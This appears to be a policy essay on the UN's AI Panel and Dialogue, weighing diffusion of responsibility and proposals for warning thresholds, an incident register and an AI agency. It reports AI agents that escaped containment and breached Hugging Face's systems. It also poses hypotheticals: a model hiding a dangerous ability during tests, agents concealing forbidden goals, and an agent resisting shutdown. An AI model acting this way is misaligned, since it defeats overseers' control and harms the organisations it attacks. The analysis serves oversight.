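The game is a poor model of AI governance because states and companies are far from identical. A company testing a new system inside its own network may be the only party able to stop the test in the first hour, and if it knows this, it has nobody to wait for. Acting would also cost some parties far more than others. Cancelling a model could cost a frontier developer more than it expects to gain itself from the added safety. Such a developer would go ahead even if it knew that nobody else would act, so diffusion of responsibility would not explain its failure to act.

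The real problem is also harder than the game because one volunteer may not be enough. One person can help a man having a seizure, but one careful developer cannot prevent an AI catastrophe if another publishes a dangerous open-weight model, so every developer with such a model has to withhold it.

Governments can also wait to see whether someone else moves first. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all three. About 84 per cent of the groups succeeded, roughly two thirds of them in the last moments. The players could wait because they knew the deadline, whereas governments may not know how much time they have left to act on AI.

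### Empty institutions

A government may know that a UN institution is weak and find this convenient. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, studied global forest politics, in which governments meet at the UN Forum on Forests but have no binding treaty against deforestation. In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), he argued that states sometimes design "decoy" institutions "whose function is to preempt governance".

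He later called such bodies empty institutions. On an episode of the Ecopolitics Podcast, he said that when campaigners demand a meaningful international policy, governments can reply that they have already established something. The institution neutralises the pressure and makes collective inaction look legitimate. If he is right, an institution can do harm even when everyone who works for it is competent and sincere.

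Dimitrov also gave a less cynical reason why weak institutions survive. States generally expect one another to deal with environmental problems together, and this keeps them from abandoning an initiative that has failed. They keep meeting, and the hollow institutions that result make people sceptical about global governance as a whole. On this account, a weak institution may have begun as a serious attempt, without any government having planned it as a decoy.

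The history of resolution 79/325 fits parts of both explanations. Negotiators first planned for the Dialogue to produce a General Assembly resolution but ended up with "common understandings". A government that wanted to avoid binding rules would have supported this change, but so would one that wanted rules and thought only a weak text could pass. It is impossible to tell from the drafts alone which motive prevailed.

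The behaviour of the United States does not fit the decoy theory well. The US government attacked the Panel and voted against its members, whereas a powerful state that opposed international rules on AI could have supported the Panel and the Dialogue and cited them as proof that the world was already dealing with the problem. The UN bodies also evidently did not lead Washington to leave decisions about advanced AI models to others. At the launch of the preliminary report on 1 July, an Al Jazeera reporter said that the US government had taken away two such models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had restored them the night before.

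This evidence is limited because the theory may fit other governments better, particularly those that want to appear active without paying for regulators. To confirm it, one would want to see a government drop a bill, or a company weaken a safeguard, and cite the UN's work as the reason. The excuse may also become more useful. In mid-2026 a minister could point only to one preliminary report and one meeting. If governments agree on common understandings in 2027, she can cite a text that every country has endorsed, even if it requires nothing of her.

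Dimitrov's argument also affects how to read the 2027 review. If governments renew both bodies, renewal alone would be weak evidence that either had reduced the risk, because states that feel unable to abandon a failed initiative would renew them too. Supporters will probably still present renewal as a sign of success.

### Removing the excuse of ignorance

The best reply to the diffusion argument is that public findings take away the excuse of ignorance. Guterres introduced the preliminary report to reporters after it had gone to every government that morning, and told them, "We can no longer say we did not know." Ressa repeated the sentence and, according to The National, called the report the moment "the world stops being able to say it didn't know".

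A minister who never received a warning can plausibly claim after a disaster that nobody could have foreseen it. If the Panel warned her government directly, she has to explain why she did nothing. The Panel cannot punish her itself, but opposition politicians, journalists and courts can confront her with its report and use it as evidence to hold her to account.

Darley and Latané's study supports this reply to some extent. Afterwards, they gave 65 of the students a list of thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds during the seizure. The most common, chosen by 26 students, was "I didn't know exactly what was happening". Twenty had suspected a fake, and 18 had not known what to do. A trusted scientific assessment can help with the first two doubts, since it describes what is happening and makes the danger harder to dismiss as hype. It helps much less with the third, because the Panel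 may not recommend a response.

But ignorance is not the only excuse for inaction. The students all heard the same cry for help, and those who thought others had heard it too were slower to act. When 193 governments receive the same report on the same morning, each knows that the other 192 have it too. A minister can then say that she knew about the risk but expected the countries with the developers and the computers to deal with it.

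At the launch, a Canadian reporter asked what the Co-Chairs would do if governments and technology companies ignored their advice. Ressa answered that the Panel provides evidence and governments decide. If governments fail to act, she continued, journalists have to take the matter to the people, and then it is up to the citizens of each country. She made clear that she was speaking for herself at this point, and her answer is reasonable in a democracy. Still, each step moved responsibility to a larger group whose members have less individual power.

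According to the UN transcript, an AFP reporter questioned the rule that keeps the Panel from recommending policy, saying that climate scientists had also spent years explaining and describing, "and it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had created the Dialogue to look for agreement on policy. His answer would be stronger if the Dialogue had a duty to decide something about the Panel's findings. Without that duty, scientists can leave the decision to the delegates, who can leave it to their governments.

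Ressa said that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and that loud voices drown them out. If few of a minister's voters have heard of a warning, she may never have to explain why she ignored it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The incident tests both charges because it was a real but limited loss of control, and it happened less than a year after the General Assembly created the two UN bodies. Most dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

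| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | Notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 1 July | The Panel | Publishes its preliminary report |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | Opens an incident after an outage; the company later resumes its tests |
| 6–7 July | The Dialogue's participants | Meet in Geneva |
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents | Regain access to the internet |
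| From 11 July | OpenAI's agents | Break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security team | Detects unusual activity and connects it to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Publish their findings |
| 21 September | The Panel | Publishes its brief |

The two companies handled the emergency themselves. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion on their own systems, and had begun to reconstruct the attack before the companies were in contact. OpenAI only discovered that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pieced this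 together from a conference presentation by the company. OpenAI then stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training of new models. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the attack, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour.

Responsibility for the emergency itself was therefore fairly clear. OpenAI was in charge of the tests and Hugging Face of its own servers, and neither company waited for a government or the UN to act.

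The diffusion of responsibility came earlier, and much of it was inside OpenAI. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant those signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. This is the problem of many hands within a single firm, since the people responsible for responding lacked information that their colleagues had.

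Outside oversight depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began more than a month after the first team noticed the problem. OpenAI disclosed the earlier signs in its own report, but it decided which events the independent researchers would examine, and neither UN body had any right to examine the rest.

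The Panel and the Dialogue could have done little to prevent the breach. On 6 and 7 July, delegates in Geneva were discussing how to keep AI safe while OpenAI was repairing the service that its agents had exploited. The delegates could not have discussed the incident, because Hugging Face disclosed it only nine days after the meeting ended. The Panel had no right to inspect the tests, and nobody had a duty to tell its members about the warning signs in May. Afterwards, the members could consult the companies informally and write a brief. They published it 26 days after the technical reports came out, which is quick for a scientific panel but far too slow to help contain an attack.

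The two bodies did not give anyone outside OpenAI the job of checking its safeguards before the tests, or give anyone the job of deciding what an inquiry should cover. This supports the charge that they leave responsibility diffused.

The case gives much less support to the charge that the UN bodies made matters worse. OpenAI's mistakes had ordinary causes, such as weak safeguards and information that did not reach the right people. Its engineers are very unlikely to have relaxed because a UN panel was studying AI, and Hugging Face had every reason to defend its own servers. One case cannot rule out a more gradual effect on governments, which might have set up stronger inspections by 2026 if the UN had done nothing. But competition with rivals and lobbying by companies could also explain their slowness, and neither depends on the UN.

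The more serious charge could gain plausibility if companies used the incident to spread the blame. OpenAI called the breach "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world", and the Panel's members suggested that AI safety may now partly concern collective security. Both statements are defensible, since other developers' agents will probably gain similar abilities. But a company could use them to present its own poor safeguards as a problem for humanity to solve.

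### If Panel members knew that a model was unsafe

The Panel's members learned about the breach after it became public. They would be in a much harder position if they learned of a danger that was still secret.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer tells three members of the Panel, in confidence, that her company's next model concealed a dangerous ability during safety tests. The company plans to release the model in three weeks. She has already told her managers, who think she misread the results. She cannot hand over the data without breaking her contract.

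The three members can ask the company about the tests, but it does not have to answer. They can propose an urgent brief, but the Panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and one person's confidential account is not research. The other 37 members may reasonably refuse to endorse a claim they cannot check. The three could tell a government, but resolution 79/325 does not name an office that must receive such a warning. They could also go to the press as private individuals, but they might be wrong, or the company might identify the engineer.

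Each of the three has a reason to wait for someone else. The two who live abroad may think the member from the company's home country should speak to its government. She may think the Co-Chairs should do it, and they may want firmer evidence before risking the Panel's reputation. If just one member had known, she would have found it harder to persuade herself that someone else was dealing with it.

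Whether the Panel's existence has made the danger worse depends mostly on what the engineer thinks the Panel can do. If she understands that its members cannot stop a release, she will probably also contact a regulator that can demand the test results. The Panel then does no harm, and its members may help her explain the danger. But if she believes the UN will deal with the problem now that she has reported it, she may not tell anyone else. The Panel will then have made the danger worse by keeping her warning from someone who could have acted on it.

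That conclusion would be wrong, however, if the engineer had no regulator to go to, or did not trust the one in her country. Without the Panel, she might have told nobody outside the company, and the Panel's members can at least help her look for someone with the power to act. If they do nothing and the model later causes a disaster, governments could question the Co-Chairs at their next session with the General Assembly, but would have no rule for judging what the three members should have done.

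## Ways to give the two bodies, or a partner, an owner's duties

The three Panel members who learn the engineer's secret have no office to warn and no rule about when to speak. Governments could create such an office and rule without a new treaty, because resolution 79/325 allows changes through the Panel's thematic briefs, the common understandings planned for 2027, and the review at which the UN General Assembly may decide whether the terms of both bodies continue.

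The review is the natural occasion to rewrite those terms, although the Assembly could amend them by resolution at any time. Most changes would need a simple majority of the countries voting, but Article 18 of the UN Charter requires two thirds for budgetary changes. The Assembly set no expiry date for the Panel, so if governments agree on nothing at the review, the present terms will probably stay in force until the members' appointments end in February 2029. Deadlock would therefore suit any government that wants the two bodies to stay weak.

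| Change | Who has to agree | Conditions of ownership it adds to | What it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules for when the Panel warns | The Panel's members | Mandate and answerability, for warnings only | Private information, authority, resources |
| A standing watch that receives incident reports | Two thirds of the Assembly, plus each government that sends reports | Mandate, information, resources | Authority |
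| A duty to answer warnings | Each government that accepts it | Governments' answerability | Authority over governments that refuse |
| Warnings sent to the Security Council | The Secretary-General, then the Council | Authority | Information; answerability of members with a veto |
| A treaty with an agency | Each country that joins | Possibly all five | Power over countries that stay out |

### Rules for warning under the present terms

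The Panel's members could commit to regular briefs on loss of control, much as the Oxford Martin researchers proposed in 2025, and announce in advance which events would make them issue a warning. The Panel has partly done this already. In its preliminary report, it promised updates through the year and briefs on developments as they arise. It also treats its September brief as open to revision and will post any new versions at the same web address.

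Thresholds would be new, and they would have to be events, whereas the asteroid network uses probabilities. Bengio suggested a starting point in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, where he named three conditions under which people might lose control of an agent: it has the wrong goal, it can act on that goal, and nothing around it prevents it from doing so. The levels below illustrate how the members might turn those conditions into rules.

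| Level | Event | What the Panel would do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two developers separately report agents that hid a forbidden goal during tests | Publish a short note within 14 days |
| Warning | An agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems without anyone telling it to | Publish a brief within 30 days |
| Alarm | People try to stop an agent, and a day later it is still running somewhere | Alert every government within 24 hours |

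OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, so under these rules a brief would have been due by 20 August. The Panel published on 21 September. A brief published by the earlier date would have been shorter and less certain, because METR and Redwood Research did not release their findings until 26 August.

Rules like these would not break the ban on prescribing policy, since they bind only the Panel's own members. They would also let outsiders check whether a warning came late, which nobody can do now. At an event reported by The Straits Times, Bengio said that anyone who shouts about AI risk can expect someone to shout back. The rules might protect the Panel's reputation, because a member who can point to a rule published months earlier is harder to accuse of alarmism.

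The main objection is that each of these events becomes known only if somebody discloses it, and a developer that fears a UN alarm has one more reason to keep quiet. The members would also have to do more unpaid work with no new staff.

### A standing watch and a register of incidents

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is the best argument for collecting incident reports in one place, which several groups were asking for by late 2026.

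Twenty-two political leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, called on 21 September for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, in a statement launched by Finland and Norway (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Three weeks later about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body with a registry of significant security incidents that should eventually be public. The body would also set standards for containing AI models that are good at cyberattacks, and the scientists want developers to begin by cutting such models off from outside networks (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). One signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, thought that isolation from the internet could have prevented the Hugging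 Face breach (UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*). At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked for openness about near misses as well as serious incidents (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

These proposals leave open who would run the register. If the Assembly attached it to the Panel, it might work as follows:

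1. In the common understandings of 2027, governments define a serious incident and each names an office to handle reports.
2. Each government requires developers on its territory to notify that office, as California already does for critical safety incidents.
3. The office removes trade secrets and passes the report to a small UN staff within a few days.
4. The staff compare it with other reports and put questions to the government or the developer.
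5. If the reports reach one of the Panel's thresholds, the staff tell its members, who decide what to publish.

The three members could then pass the engineer's secret to an analyst on duty, whose job would be to ask the company's home government about the tests that same day.

The Assembly could give the staff a right to request information from developers. Companies could still refuse, but the staff could publish a list of unanswered requests, and a regulator with the power to compel answers could ask the same questions. The staff would need regular UN funding, because their monitoring would be permanent and donations may stop after an unfavorable report. They should also work separately from the Panel's members, some of whom are employed by companies whose rivals' failures would be in the files.

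Experience with air accidents suggests how well governments would comply. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's Annex 13, investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. AVweb's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* cites airline trade association figures showing that investigators completed their work on only 140 of 268 accidents, or 52 per cent, from 2018 to 2023. The Flight Safety Foundation, using other data, found final reports for 58 per cent of airline accidents between 2020 and 2024 but only 41 per cent of the fatal ones. Its president, Hassan Shahidi, said in The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* that agencies usually blame a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because investigators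 suspect someone crashed the aircraft deliberately.

AI would have both problems, and they would probably be worse. Most countries lack people who can assess a frontier model, and a report on an escaped agent could embarrass a leading national company or reveal a weakness to attackers. But the aviation industry learns a great deal from the half of its reports that appear. For AI, having half the reports would be a large improvement on hearing only what companies choose to disclose.

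Some officials may also think their own law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act can deal with rogue AI systems, although the Commission's president had signed the leaders' call less than three weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible if Virkkunen meant risks inside Europe. European inspectors cannot act against an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California until it reaches Europe.

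### A duty to answer

The mayor in the flood example changed her behaviour because the law made her decide within two hours and publish her reasons. Governments could accept a similar rule for the Panel's warnings. In aviation, Annex 13 already requires a country that receives a safety recommendation from another country's investigators to reply within 90 days, stating what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing.

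Suppose the Panel warned that a new type of agent could resist being switched off. Within 30 days, each participating government would publish whether any company on its territory trains or runs such agents, and what the government has done about them or why it has done nothing. The UN would post the replies side by side, with a blank next to each country that had not answered. Ministers could then check whether another government was handling the risk instead of assuming that one was.

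The Assembly can only recommend this, so the duty would have to start with countries that volunteer. The countries behind the leaders' call are obvious candidates, although their text includes no duty to respond. Most of them would have little to report on the first question, since few countries have a frontier developer. They could still report on the data centres they host and on whether their power companies and hospitals use the agents in question.

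The obvious weakness is that a government can reply on time without saying anything of substance. Small ministries might copy each other's answers. The two countries whose answers matter most, the United States and China, did not sign the call. A blank next to their names would embarrass them but would not stop a release.

### The Security Council and emergency platforms

The Panel could instead send its warning to the UN Secretary-General, who can take it to the Security Council, which has the power to act. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. He would write to the Council's president, and the Council would meet and could, in principle, order every country to cut an escaped AI agent off from its networks. The Council may also discuss military AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue may not, so the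 Secretary-General could add military information that the Panel has no right to consider.

Guterres has used Article 99 once, when he wrote to the Security Council about the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for a ceasefire resolution, Britain abstained, and the United States vetoed it. Two days is fast enough for many AI emergencies, but Article 99 does not override a veto. None of the leaders of the five countries with a veto signed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

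It is also not entirely clear who would advise the Secretary-General. He has his own Scientific Advisory Board, separate from the Panel, and its *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* warned that deception by AI can lead to loss of control. The Board and the Panel can check each other's work, but unless somebody decides which of them must tell him about a dangerous AI agent, each could leave it to the other.

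On 24 November 2026 Guterres spoke to the Council about AI, in a debate covered by Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He told governments to use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways of verifying risks, and a framework with independent oversight. Those are rules for ordinary times and would not settle what the Council does in an emergency. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so any emergency arrangement will depend on his successor.

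Governments made a different provision for emergencies in Action 54 of the Pact for the Future, which asks the Secretary-General to draft protocols for "emergency platforms". These are temporary arrangements through which he could bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others during a complex global shock. Such a platform could get electricity suppliers, cloud companies and ministries talking within hours of a large attack by AI agents. It would have no power to give orders, and governments insisted that it must not become a standing institution. It would also usually come too late, because the Pact defines a complex global shock as an event that is already severely harming many countries. The platform could limit the damage from a bounded loss of control but would not help prevent a strict one.

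### A treaty and an agency

A treaty could meet all five conditions among the countries that joined it. Member states would create an agency, pay for it, open their laboratories to its inspectors and agree in advance what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The Panel would become the agency's scientific arm and report at fixed intervals, as the ozone experts do. Inspectors and diplomats would carry out the other duties.

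In 2024 the UN's advisory body thought it too early for such an agency but left the possibility open. In 2025 experts advising the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, proposed a framework convention on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They also wanted a feasibility study for a UN agency on it. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with strong enforcement. Ressa announced the call at the UN, five months before the Assembly appointed her to the Panel. Guterres was still asking governments to develop a framework when he spoke in Barbados five weeks before the call's deadline, and he suggested that they take another year.

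The leaders' call of September 2026 has gone furthest politically. Its signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Hindustan Times points out that the statement doesn't create an agency or specify thresholds, and that governments would have to negotiate both.

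The two sponsors do not fully agree on where the institution should be. Stubb told Politico that Finland would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN's name. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take it up, which he considered more focused groups (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). Both groups include the United States, and the G20 also includes China, but most of the countries that the Dialogue was meant to bring in belong to neither.

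Those countries have their own conditions. At the summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants asked for regional pools of AI processors. Many of them would see an agency that offered only inspections as a way to keep the present order in place. The ozone fund suggests that paying for access can win wide support. The IAEA offers a similar bargain, because it helps countries use nuclear technology as well as inspecting them. An AI agency that did both would have the same conflict of interest as the American office that promoted and regulated offshore drilling, unless its founders kept the two jobs separate.

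The comparison with the IAEA also has a technical weakness. IAEA inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, which is hard to make and gives off radiation. But somebody can copy a finished AI model onto a few drives, and nothing will be missing. AI inspectors would probably have to concentrate on the large data centres where companies train models, before a finished model exists to be copied.

Time may be the greater difficulty. President Eisenhower proposed the atomic agency in December 1953, and it began in July 1957 with much weaker inspection powers than it later gained. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling, even if only every seven months, it will grow more than 70-fold in the same amount of time.

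### What more power would cost

Oweke describes the relationship between science and policy as a fragile balance. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence. According to Oweke, institutions that lose this balance lose their authority and decline.

The changes above would disturb it to different degrees. Publishing thresholds should not disturb it at all, because nobody outside the Panel loses anything. A duty to answer would make each warning more burdensome for the governments that receive it, so they would want some control over the wording, as they have in the climate panel. If a warning automatically sent a case to the Security Council, the scientists would come under pressure. Some might soften a finding to avoid a crisis between nuclear powers, and others might make it sound more serious to force a meeting.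 It would be safer for the Panel to publish what it finds and for an official who answers to governments to decide where the finding goes next.

The members' politics are already a complication. Bengio signed the scientists' letter three weeks after the Panel had published a brief on the same breach. The brief reviewed possible responses and deliberately recommended none. Bengio signed as an individual and had said he would take part in policy debates, but a government that dislikes the Panel's findings can now argue that its Co-Chair decided on the remedy first. That would be a nuisance today, but if the Panel had a right to demand a company's files, the company's lawyers would use the same argument against it.

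Major states could also withdraw their limited consent. The United States objected to the Panel even when it had no powers. If the Panel gained a right to request information, Washington might discourage American developers from talking to it even informally, and its members could end up knowing less than before. This danger is real but limited. Developers have their own reasons to stay in contact, including foreign customers and a share of the blame if something goes wrong, and the Panel now gets so little private information that it has little to lose.

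The powers to collect information seem worth the risk if separate staff hold them. Automatic consequences seem too risky, at least while the Panel is so new. Many governments have barely had time to learn whether they trust it, and a single false alarm that closed ports or shut down networks could end the Panel.

### The decision in 2027

Governments have two scheduled chances to act. One is the second Dialogue in May 2027, where they could agree on what counts as a serious incident and which office in each country receives reports. Spain, which helped lead the talks on resolution 79/325, and Estonia, which co-chaired the first Dialogue, both signed the leaders' call. Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, whose ambassadors will draft the common understandings, were not among the first signatories, but the call remains open for signature.

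The review follows in the session that opens in September 2027, and the extra year Guterres suggested for a framework runs out in November. A resolution creating the watch would need two thirds of the votes because it would cost money. The 117 countries that voted for the Panel's members would easily be enough if they all voted for it, but promising to report its own companies' accidents is a much bigger commitment for a government than supporting 40 experts. The largest contributor to the budget is also the Panel's main opponent. Since the Assembly normally adopts each year's budget in late December, the first analysts could start work in January 2028, 18 months after the breach of Hugging Face.
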